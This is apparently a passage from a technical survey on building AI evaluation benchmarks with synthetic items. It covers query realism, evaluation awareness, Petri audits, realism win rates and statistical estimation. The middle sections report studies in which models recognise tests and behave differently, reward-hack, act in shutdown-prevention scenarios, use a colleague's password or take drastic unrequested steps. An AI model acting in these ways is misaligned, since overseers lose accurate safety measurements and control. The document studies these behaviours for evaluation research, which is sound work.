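A generator can also use words that the user would learn only from the answer. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) looked for such words in 77,004 queries that eight models wrote on 100 search topics. Crowd workers had already written queries for each topic after reading only a short description of what the searcher wanted. One description was about a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. The workers searched for its symptoms in humans, while a model asked for guidance on "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob".

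Ma and colleagues flagged terms that were prominent in the relevant documents but absent from both the description and every human query. These made up 7.4% of the meaningful terms and occurred in 97 of the 100 topics. The true rate is probably lower, since human reviewers using a lenient standard confirmed only 68% of the flagged terms they checked. Two of the five prompts also deliberately showed the model material from the documents. No prompt eliminated the flagged terms, but choosing among finished queries removed 99% of the detected cases.

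The equivalent for spreadsheet conflicts is a message that mentions a duplicate order before anyone has found one. The effect on scores may be small, because these terms explained less than 2% of the variation in Ma and colleagues' evaluation results.

Differences in how users behave over a whole conversation can matter more. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares people with language models that play customers. Short turns made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information and stayed patient when the AI agent made mistakes. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, a bias of up to 14 points. With a 14-point bias, an estimate from 500 generated conflicts would be less accurate than one from 20 real conflicts.

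*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) also found real conversations harder. The researchers asked a model to list lasting facts about each user, such as a profession, and had people check the lists. The share of doubtful or wrong entries was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. However, a random selection of real users was no more diverse than the synthetic users, because many talked only about coding.

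### Car searches, written for a study and typed by shoppers

People asked to write the missing queries may not write realistic ones. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues compared three sources of car searches for Autotrader UK, an online marketplace. Six language models generated 118,098 queries, each from a list of search filters such as a make and a maximum price. A month of live traffic supplied 15,304 queries, and nine annotators produced 1,214 with matching filters.

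| | Generated | Written for the study | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 17.6 words | 14.3 words | 4.8 words |
| Two words or fewer | 0.9% | 0.4% | 47.3% |
| Contains "I", "my" or similar | 11–20%, by prompt | 58.7% | 5.2% |
| Average number of filters | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The annotators' queries specified only slightly more filters than live ones but used three times as many words. Much of the extra length comes from the task. For 1,058 of the queries, annotators read a card describing a shopper's situation and wrote a search for it. These averaged 15.0 words. The other 156 began with a query of the annotator's own choosing and averaged 9.5 words, still twice the average for shoppers on the site, who typed things like "BMW 330i".

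The Warsaw students' questions also came from a study. Kucia and Gawlik suspect that survey fatigue made the questions shorter than they would be if put to a chatbot, so collecting queries by request can make them too long or too short.

Ventirozos and colleagues used nine prompt settings to test what personas add. Eight used different combinations of three kinds of instruction, or none of them: personality traits, vague adjectives such as "decent", and sentence forms such as noun phrases. The ninth described people from a particular British postcode area. For each setting, they trained a small model to turn queries into filters and tested it on the annotators' queries.

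Adding personality traits improved the model's accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points in all four comparisons where nothing else changed. But the traits also made queries 3.4 words longer and more likely to use the first person, much like the annotators' own queries. When used alone, the traits moved the queries further from live traffic.

Instructions about sentence form moved queries closer to live traffic in all four comparisons, although the queries still averaged 16 to 17 words. The clipped phrasing these instructions can produce tends to drop words such as "under" and "within". A query like "Focus £5,000" doesn't show whether the price is a minimum or a maximum, so an answer key based on a maximum may be wrong.

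The choice of reference queries therefore affects which prompt looks best. Across the nine settings, closeness to the card-based queries had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the trained model's accuracy. For closeness to live traffic, the correlation was 0.35, which could be chance. Ventirozos and colleagues never scored the models on live queries, so it remains unknown whether personality traits would help real shoppers. A builder who checks realism against queries written for a study may end up with synthetic queries that resemble those of study participants rather than real users.

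### What usage records leave out

Live traffic also misses people who gave up. Someone whose first spreadsheet question got a useless answer may never send another, which makes the category look rarer than the need for it. The log often doesn't show that anything went wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was that the user left.

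Surveys can reach people who gave up, but respondents answer from memory. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites evidence that Facebook users overestimate how long they spend on the site and underestimate how often they visit. Someone recalling a question for a survey may likewise word it more neatly than they would have typed it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) checks for such differences by pairing survey answers with the same users' conversations, which requires access to private logs.

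Public logs are a doubtful substitute. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with private records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat overrepresents heavy users and contains many templated requests that look like automated traffic. Simple factual lookups made up 49% of Copilot conversations at the end of the study period, but 17% of WildChat's. Heavy Copilot users also wrote more complex messages than light users, even in their first conversations. A few such people could have sent most of the company's 20 spreadsheet conflicts. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing in WildChat, notes that outsiders can hardly measure the skew because companies keep most chat data private.

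Privacy rules affect rare categories most. Hicke and Tomlinson report only averages over more than 200 users, and Tamkin and colleagues' system for summarising Claude conversations drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Autotrader's screening for personal data removed 1.7% of logged queries, but a similar rule could remove most of a category in which people naturally mention names, addresses or family circumstances. The company might be unable to share even the 20 spreadsheet conflicts it has, because they may contain customer records.

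The comparisons are also weakest for rare categories, where benchmark builders need them most. Of the 322 student questions in Warsaw, about seven concerned internships and four concerned theses, compared with about 180 and 117 generated ones. The student samples are too small to show whether the generator wrote realistic thesis questions.

Kucia and Gawlik advise developers to collect 50 to 100 real queries before launch. That many queries would reveal a general difference in length or vagueness, but a random sample of 100 from the company's users would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a spreadsheet conflict. The company could ask users specifically for spreadsheet conflicts, but it might get the longer, tidier requests that people write for a study.

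## Tests on the evaluated models: whether they recognise synthetic items

An artificial-looking item can also distort a score because the evaluated model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It matters most in safety categories, which are meant to show what a model does when the consequences are real. For example, the company wants to know how often its assistant would comply with a user's request to alter a stock count to hide a theft.

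Suppose the assistant complies with 10% of such requests when it takes them as genuine, but with only 2% when it suspects a test. It suspects a test on 60% of generated items and on 10% of real requests. It then complies with 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2% of the generated items and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2% of the real requests, so the test understates the failure rate by 4 points. If the two sets are otherwise alike, the general formula is:

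bias = (*r*_test − *r*_use) × (*f*_suspicious − *f*_trusting)

Here *r* is how often the model suspects a test, and *f* is how often it fails when it does and when it does not. The bias disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in real use, or if its failure rate is the same in both cases.

### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest measure is a count of unprompted remarks such as "this may be a test". A judge model searches for them in the conversation and, where available, in the evaluated model's written reasoning. The count misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS.

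A tester can also show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it was a test, but some models mistake real conversations for tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate real coding sessions, and it sometimes confidently labelled them as tests.

They prefer to compare transcripts in pairs. The tester gives a judge model one synthetic transcript and one real one, tells it that one of them comes from a test, and has it rank them by realism. The tester repeats this with many real transcripts. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the synthetic transcript higher. If the judge ranks a generated spreadsheet conversation above 6 of 20 real ones, its win rate is 30%. A rate near 50% means that the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart.

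*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that unprompted remarks give a lower bound on recognition, while a direct comparison is probably closer to an upper bound. In ordinary use, nobody tells a model to look for a test or gives it a real conversation for comparison.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in late 2026 a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts.

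### Petri's realism classifier

Much of this research uses Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025 for testing how models behave in simulated situations. An auditor model takes a short description of a scenario, invents a user and a setting, and exchanges messages with the evaluated model. It also writes the results of any tools that the evaluated model calls. A judge model then rates the transcript. Each item is a whole conversation, and any message or tool result the auditor writes could reveal that the conversation is a test.

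Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the auditor's steps before the evaluated model sees it. Any step the classifier flags as too implausible goes back to the auditor to be rewritten. This process can repair conversations that a filter on finished items could only discard.

The classifier has to leave some suspicious features in place. Anthropic adopts a distinction between task cues and setting cues from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Task cues are part of what the scenario tests, such as unusual authority, access to sensitive information or contradictory goals. Setting cues are avoidable, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results or obviously planted bait. In the theft example, the request to hide missing stock is a task cue, while a stock file with only round quantities is a setting cue. The boundary is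 not always clear, and Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes intervenes too often or too rarely.

Anthropic also rewrote the scenario descriptions by hand. It added specific names and places, removed wording that suggested nobody was watching, and made opportunities for misbehaviour subtler and had them appear later. It then audited ten models, with two auditors and three judges. For Claude models, the median relative drop in measured awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios alone and 47.3% with both. At that median, a model that had mentioned tests in 20% of audits would mention them in about 10.5% with both changes.

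These figures include only recognition that models stated, and Anthropic had used the same kind of statement to refine its changes. It expected unstated recognition to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests that some had missed the better-hidden opportunities. A lower failure rate on a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model never engaged with the situation. According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation for the tool, the realism filter is off by default, so builders have to enable it. When on, it requires a minimum realism score of 0.6.

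### Real files and human-like prompts

Kissane and colleagues, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program for outside researchers, tried to prevent setting cues. An ordinary Petri auditor has to invent the evaluated model's instructions, its tools and any code it works on, so the researchers gave the auditor a library of real examples to copy or adapt.

They tested this on five scenarios about reward hacking, which means satisfying a measure of success without doing the work. In each, a user asks for a bug fix and says not to change the tests, but one test is impossible to pass honestly. With ten audits per scenario, the average win rate against real coding sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged the synthetic transcript as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to track.

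The real material does not have to match the scenario closely. In another test, less relevant codebases gave only slightly lower win rates, although the auditor more often made up its own codebase instead of using the real one. For spreadsheet conflicts, the company could plant errors in real ledgers, with customer details removed, instead of having the generator make up the files.

More human-like prompts helped much less. For scenarios about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real user messages, which helped little. A stronger approach used a large language model without chat training to write the user's messages on request, after it had seen many descriptions paired with real messages. This raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47%, close to what a real message would get, but did not improve the win rate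 of the whole audit.

The judge's reasoning helps explain why. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of transcripts before the change and 7% after it, but it still often cited the scenario's harmful nature and a story that developed too neatly. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it also cited harmful content, but rarely a neat story. The neat story is therefore a setting cue that better planning by the auditor might remove. These results are less discouraging for single-message items, which have no story for a model to recognise.

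### Holding the task constant

A tester needs synthetic and real transcripts of the same tasks to separate the effect of the setting from that of the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, started with their institute's records of Claude Code, a programming assistant. A language model summarised each task, and an improved version of Petri simulated the same tasks using instructions and tools in the style of Claude Code. They then asked Claude models which transcript in a pair came from an evaluation.

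Most of the models did worse than guessing, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. A simulated setting can therefore be nearly indistinguishable from a real one when the task is ordinary. But when scenarios in the same simulation gave a model a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models tested judged them more like tests than the real sessions, often because the stakes were so high.

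Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, go further by starting each item with a real conversation. They cut off a public coding session partway through and have an auditor continue it, for up to three exchanges, towards a situation that tests whether the model oversteps its instructions. In one scenario, the model's password fails and a colleague's working password is in a nearby file.

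The continued audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions they came from and 29% for audits built from scratch. The right standard for this judge and these references is 43% rather than 50%. But the 90 continued audits came from only ten sessions, and 92% of the variation in their win rates was between sessions. Allowing for this, the interval for the difference from the real sessions runs from −4.0 to +1.5 percentage points.

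The high win rate may be partly due to the real text at the start, which the judge also reads. Still, a scan of all 900 audits in the study for remarks about testing found only five in which the model was unsure whether it was being tested and none in which it was certain that it was. The scan also flagged one of 100 real sessions. The company could try the same approach with its other spreadsheet conversations, of which there are about 580, by having a generator continue them with a second file that disagrees with the first. This would make the context realistic, but it would not show how people really phrase a conflict.

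### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues use the evaluated model itself to find the giveaways. Their method, critique refinement, works as follows at each turn:

1. The auditor drafts four possible next actions.
2. A copy of the evaluated model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy picks the more realistic version. This happens twice for each draft.
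4. The four winners compete in pairs, and the audit continues with the final winner.

In a separate experiment on coding scenarios, the evaluated model ran inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, which supplied genuine instructions and tool definitions. The table shows realism win rates. Each model was its own judge, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Evaluated model | Ordinary audits | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audits | Inside a real coding tool |
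|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped every model, and combining them in coding scenarios helped more than either alone. But two models still recognised more than nine in ten synthetic transcripts after critique refinement. A single model both chose the drafts and judged the result, which may have inflated the gain.

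The more the auditor refined its actions for realism, the less closely the conversations followed their scenario descriptions. The loss was steepest for GPT-5.5, whose criticisms took the scenario's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Using Opus 4.8 as the critic reversed most of the loss. The gains in realism persisted among conversations that still followed their scenarios. A builder who optimises for realism therefore needs to check again that each item belongs to its category.

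### How fragile the win rate is

A judge's choice between two transcripts can depend on which one comes first. In a test with ten Petri transcripts and ten real conversations, Sonnet 4.5 favoured whichever came second. The synthetic transcripts' win rate was 30 to 43 points higher when they came second, depending on the scenario. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet sometimes described the same transcript as a constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine work when it came second.

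Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the effect of position, but the win rate still disagreed with the same judges' ratings of single transcripts. After averaging, synthetic transcripts won 28% to 45% of comparisons with Sonnet as the judge and 4% to 7% with Opus. When each judge rated transcripts one at a time, no synthetic transcript scored higher than any real one, which would imply a win rate of zero. It is unclear which format better reflects what a model notices during a live conversation, so a builder should report the win rate alongside other measures.

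A high win rate may also mean the judge is weak. In a small pilot with transcripts built from real files and instructions, Opus 4.5 never chose the synthetic transcript in 50 comparisons, even when it was in the favoured second position. Those scenarios involved shutdown and monitoring, so the result doesn't contradict the 32.8% for reward hacking, where Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. It does mean a company should not rely on a judge weaker than the model it plans to test.

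The win rate also depends on the reference transcripts. Kissane and colleagues used sets of only 25 to 30 transcripts, and the coding sessions among them mostly had lower stakes than a typical audit. A judge can therefore pick out the test by choosing the more dramatic transcript, without detecting anything artificial. It is safer to compare two generation methods using the same judge, references and mix of presentation orders than to treat a single win rate as the chance that a model will recognise a test.

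### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate, which is how often a judge mistook the synthetic transcript for the real one, sevenfold. Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. They caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested. At a win rate of 32.8%, the judge still identified the synthetic transcript about two-thirds of the time.

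*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by peralice (2026), reports a large change in behaviour in an environment designed to tempt models into taking shortcuts. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This comparison is tentative, because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment, but it suggests that a check on one model may not hold for the next.

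In Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content reduced remarks about testing and increased misaligned behaviour, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. This supports the worry that models look safer than they are when they recognise a test. However, the same features might also help a model notice dangerous requests, so suppressing them might make it less careful for reasons unrelated to recognising tests.

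Recognition can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The tasks required an agent to respond properly to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered the rate substantially. A model that is trying to pass a test may therefore fail because it has guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

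The company can run a similar check by giving its assistant the same generated items twice, once with a line saying that they belong to a test. A large difference in scores would suggest that the assistant performs differently when it recognises a test. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the extra line would add no information if the assistant had already recognised the items as a test.

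### When the request itself is the cue

Spreadsheet conflicts are part of ordinary work, so most of their cues should lie in the setting, where a builder can remove them. Rare harmful categories are harder to make realistic. In one of Kissane and colleagues' scenarios, a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Using real files and instructions left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real files and instructions to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

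Real conversations can also look synthetic to a model. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 ranked those with harmful requests as the least realistic and coding sessions as the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A realism filter that uses a judge with this bias could therefore discard genuine harmful requests.

Souly and colleagues argue that task cues need not invalidate a score. If the same tasks occur in real use, they should raise similar suspicions there, so the difference in recognition is close to zero. In the theft example, an assistant that suspects a test whenever someone asks it to hide missing stock would also suspect one when a real thief asks. This argument requires the test to contain the same mix of tasks as real use. In a rare category, a builder may have too few real requests to check that, and some of the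 risks that safety researchers test for arise only in jobs that models probably do not yet do.

Removing the cue also changes what the items measure. Suppose the company generates 100 blunt requests to hide a theft and 100 that present the theft as a routine stock correction. Its assistant complies with 2% of the blunt requests and 20% of the disguised ones, which is 11% overall. A filter that keeps 20 blunt and 80 disguised requests raises the rate to 16.4%, although the assistant has not changed.

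Critique refinement, for example, made audits less overt and more gradual, and the rating for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm built gradually into routine work, where it had refused when the ordinary audits presented the harm openly. GPT-5.5's rating fell. Many of its concerning actions had been drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the more realistic audits no longer provoked them. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that these differences came from how the models responded, since the audits had changed in much the same way for all of them.

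A builder can limit this problem by filtering only for setting cues and scoring blunt and disguised requests separately. In the example, the company would report 2% and 20%. The filter could still change the number of items behind each figure, but it would not change the mix of blunt and disguised requests within a score. Combining the two figures into a single failure rate for the category would still require weights from real use.

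## Estimation: combining a few real items with many synthetic ones

Suppose the company has 20 real spreadsheet conflicts and 400 synthetic ones that passed its filters. It can report the score on either set or combine the two. The best choice depends on how biased the synthetic items are, which the company does not know.

### When the synthetic set alone is more accurate

Let θ be the assistant's true success rate on real conflicts, *b* the synthetic bias and *S* the score on the synthetic set. Over many possible synthetic sets, *S* averages θ + *b*. Its error, *S* − θ, is therefore *b* plus a random deviation *e* that averages zero. The square of the error is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². On average the middle term disappears and *e*² becomes the variance of the score, which gives the rule for combining the two kinds of error:

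mean squared error = bias² + variance

If the true success rate is 70%, an estimate from 20 real items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or 10.2 points. For 400 independent synthetic items with about the same variance per item, it is 2.3 points. The synthetic set alone is more accurate than the real set if its bias *b* is below about 10 points, since *b*² must be less than 0.21/20 − 0.21/400. With 100 real items the threshold falls to 4 points, and with 400 the synthetic set cannot be more accurate even if it has no bias.

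On generated CondaQA questions, models scored 7 points too high on average. With a bias of that size, 400 synthetic items would give a more accurate estimate than 20 real items but a less accurate one than 100 real items. With a bias as large as the drop of about 30 points in Warsaw, the synthetic estimate would be much less accurate than one from even 20 real items.

When synthetic items resemble each other, the set can tolerate less bias before it becomes less accurate than the real items. If the 400 conflicts came from 20 seeds, with a correlation of 0.74 between items from the same seed, they would be worth about 27 independent items. The synthetic set would then give the more accurate estimate only if its bias were below 5 points.

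### The best weights, and why the company cannot find them

If the company knew the bias exactly, it could subtract it. If it knew only the size of the bias and not its direction, it could still choose the best weighted average of the two scores. With a weight *w* on the synthetic score, the mean squared error is *w*²(*V*ₛ + *b*²) + (1 − *w*)²*V*ᵣ, where *V*ₛ and *V*ᵣ are the variances of the synthetic and real scores. The smallest error comes from:

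*w* = *V*ᵣ / (*V*ᵣ + *V*ₛ + *b*²)

If the synthetic items have a bias of 10 points, this puts half the weight on each set, and the typical error is 7.2 points, compared with more than 10 for either set alone. Pooling the 420 items gives the synthetic ones 95% of the weight regardless of their bias, and with the same 10-point bias the typical error is 9.8 points.

Twenty real items are too few to show that the bias is small. Even if the synthetic and real scores were equal, the bias could plausibly be 20 points in either direction. Subtracting the estimated bias from the synthetic score does not help, because the estimate is the synthetic score minus the real score, so the result is just the real score.

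The company could replace *b*² in the formula with the squared difference between its two scores. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) studies weights of this kind. The table shows typical errors in points for the company's case, assuming normally distributed scores. Using only the 20 real items gives a typical error of 10.2 points in every row.

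| True bias | Synthetic set alone | Best weight on synthetic set | Error with best weight | Error with estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 95% | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 78% | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 50% | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 15.2 | 31% | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 21% | 9.1 | 11.0 |

Estimating the weight loses most of the benefit of good synthetic items, and it gives worse results than ignoring those items when their bias exceeds about 15 points. The error is limited, though, because a large bias usually produces a large difference between the real and synthetic scores, which reduces the weight on the synthetic set. The paper's bound implies an error of at most 14.6 points here, however biased the generator is. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that such methods do poorly when the bias is comparable to 1/√*n*, which is about 22 points for 20 items.

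*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets synthetic data influence a test only within limits set by the real data. Suppose the company wants to show that its assistant succeeds more than half the time. On the real conflicts alone, a test at the 5% level requires at least 15 correct answers out of 20. The method also accepts 14 if the pooled set passes at the 5% level and the real set passes at a looser level, such as 7%.

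If the true success rate is 70% and the synthetic items agree, the chance of passing rises from 42% to 61%. If the true rate is 50% and the synthetic items are badly misleading, the chance of wrongly passing rises from 2.1% to 5.8%, still within the 7% limit. But even perfect synthetic items cannot reduce the requirement below 14, so the gain is modest.

### Estimating the bias in other categories

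Comparing real and synthetic items in one neighbouring category gives the company a single estimate of the bias. Repeating the comparison in every category with hundreds of real queries also shows how much the bias varies between categories.

Suppose synthetic scores are too high by 8 points on average across 20 categories with plenty of real items, and the true biases have a standard deviation of 5 points between categories. If the assistant scores 80% on the synthetic spreadsheet conflicts, the corrected score is 72%. Its typical error is 5.6 points, which combines 2.3 points from the choice of synthetic items, 5 from the variation in bias and about 1 from estimating the average bias. The correction removes the average bias, so most of the remaining error comes from how much the bias varies between categories.

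Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, also turn the measured gaps into a confidence interval. They shift and widen the ordinary synthetic interval according to the spread of gaps on earlier tasks. They tested this on 33 averages from an American election survey, with GPT-3.5 simulating the respondents. Intervals that treated its answers as real contained the true average only 3% of the time. The adjusted intervals contained it 97% of the time, but their median width was 30 points on a 100-point scale.

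In a second test, an AI rater predicted how often people would prefer each of 73 models' answers. Ordinary intervals contained the human result for 19% of models. The adjusted intervals, which had a median width of 6.7 points, contained it for all of them. Both tests support the method, but neither used generated test items, since the survey had synthetic answers and the preference test had real prompts with synthetic ratings.

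The guarantee can require very wide intervals. Tan and Zrnic ran a simulation with 40 earlier tasks, whose biases averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 10. The 90% intervals averaged 51 points wide, falling to 26 points when the standard deviation was 2.5. For comparison, 14 correct answers on 20 real conflicts give a 90% Wilson interval 32 points wide. Even a simpler version of the method needs at least 39 comparison categories for a 95% interval. The company has exactly 39 others, so its adjustment would run from the smallest observed gap to the largest.

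All this assumes that the rare category is exchangeable with the others, roughly meaning that its bias behaves like another random draw from the same population. Tan and Zrnic stress that researchers have to justify this assumption. It could easily fail here if the generator does worse on rare requests. The guarantee also holds only on average over categories, not for spreadsheet conflicts in particular.

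Giving more weight to similar categories, such as other spreadsheet tasks, makes the assumption more plausible. The company can also check its method by treating each category that has many real items as if it were rare, predicting its bias from the other categories and comparing the prediction with the measured value. This check would detect a bias that varies widely across categories, but not one that appears only in rare categories.

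### Partial pooling

Suppose the assistant solved 12 of the 20 real conflicts, or 60%. That score has a typical error of 10.2 points, while the corrected synthetic score of 72% has a typical error of 5.6 points. The best weights for combining them are therefore about 23% for the real score and 77% for the synthetic one. The combined estimate is 69%, with a typical error of 4.9 points, about half that of the real score alone, provided that the bias carries over.

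This is a form of partial pooling, which moves an estimate based on little data towards the average of related groups. The estimate moves further when the group's own data is noisier and when the groups are more alike. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses partial pooling to correct judge models when each scoring rubric has only about five trusted ratings. That is too few to determine a rubric's correction on their own, so the method pools information across rubrics. According to the paper, no later correction can fix a judge's scores on a rubric where they barely follow human scores. Correction also can't fix results on synthetic items that a model passes or fails for reasons unrelated to the real task.

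Builders can pool success rates without using synthetic items. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools them across subdomains within a domain. A subdomain's estimate depends mainly on its own data when it has many observations, and more on data from the other subdomains when it has few.

If the assistant averages 80% across the company's other categories, with a standard deviation of 8 points between their true rates, partial pooling raises the estimate for spreadsheet conflicts from 60% to 73%. Across many categories, such estimates are more accurate than raw scores, with a typical error here of 6.5 points instead of 11. But the company wanted a separate category to find out whether the assistant is unusually weak on spreadsheet conflicts, and this calculation assumes from the start that it probably isn't. Pooling the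 biases is safer for that purpose because it assumes that the generator makes similar mistakes in different categories, not that the assistant does equally well in them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another group of methods corrects many cheap measurements with a few trusted ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with *n* items that have both a trusted label *Y* and a model's prediction *f*, and *N* further items that have only a prediction. Their estimate of the average label is:

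estimate = (average of *f* over the *N* items) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* items)

The second term measures how far the predictions are off, and subtracting it removes their bias. The 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*)

Suppose the company has 2,000 real requests for help with emails. A judge model passes 80% of the assistant's answers. People grade 100 of those answers and pass 76, while the judge passes 85 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is therefore 9 points too high, and the corrected success rate is 80 − 9 = 71%.

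If the judge disagrees with people on 13 of the 100 answers, passing 11 that they fail and failing 2 that they pass, the standard error is 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 points from the 100 human grades alone. Adding the judge therefore reduces the standard error about as much as 40 extra human grades would. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain of about 50% in effective sample size when estimating the accuracy of image classifiers.

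The "synthetic data" in the subtitle of *AutoEval Done Right* are model-generated labels for real images. This matters because the formula assumes that the *n* labelled items and the *N* unlabelled ones come from the same population.

If the company replaces the 2,000 real emails with synthetic ones, the first term becomes the judge's average on synthetic emails. The second term still corrects for the judge's mistakes, but not for differences between synthetic and real emails. If the synthetic emails are 10 points easier, the result is about 10 points too high, with a narrow interval around it. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of difference between the two samples, but 20 real conflicts are too few to show how synthetic conflicts differ from real ones.

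Even with real inputs, having few labels limits the gain. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ on the predictions, where 0 ignores them and 1 gives the original formula. In large samples, the best λ never makes the estimate worse, but the company has to estimate λ from the same few labels. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues show that the predictions help only if their correlation with the *n* labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), or 0.24 for 20 labels. Splitting the labels to avoid bias in the estimate raises this threshold to 0.35.

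Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, borrow labels from related tasks to improve the predictions. They prove that, in large samples, this beats a well-chosen λ only if the relationship between predictions and labels is nonlinear. Borrowing labels would therefore offer no extra gain if the judge were too generous by the same number of points on every task.

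Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, developed a method for wholly synthetic texts. They generate each synthetic text from one real text, so that results on the two can be correlated, and estimate from the data how much weight to give the synthetic texts. If the results are unrelated, the method relies on the labelled real data alone, at least in large samples. But it also uses a large collection of unlabelled real texts, which the company doesn't have because it has already scored all 20 of its real conflicts.

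*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on a model's true error from a few real samples and many synthetic ones. The limits tighten as the generator gets closer to the real distribution. The method beat the alternatives tested on simulated and tabular data, but the company would still have to know how good its generator is.

These methods can only use information about real spreadsheet conflicts that comes from the 20 real examples, from unscored real examples or from an assumption about other categories.

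### Allocating items and recovering the overall score

A builder with a fixed budget also has to decide how many items each category gets. Setting a minimum for each category is a compromise between allocating items in proportion to traffic and splitting them equally. For *MIRRORBENCH*, a benchmark of how well language models imitate human users, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew 795 conversations from four datasets. They divided each dataset into groups, for example by topic or length, and sampled the groups in proportion to their size, with a minimum for each.

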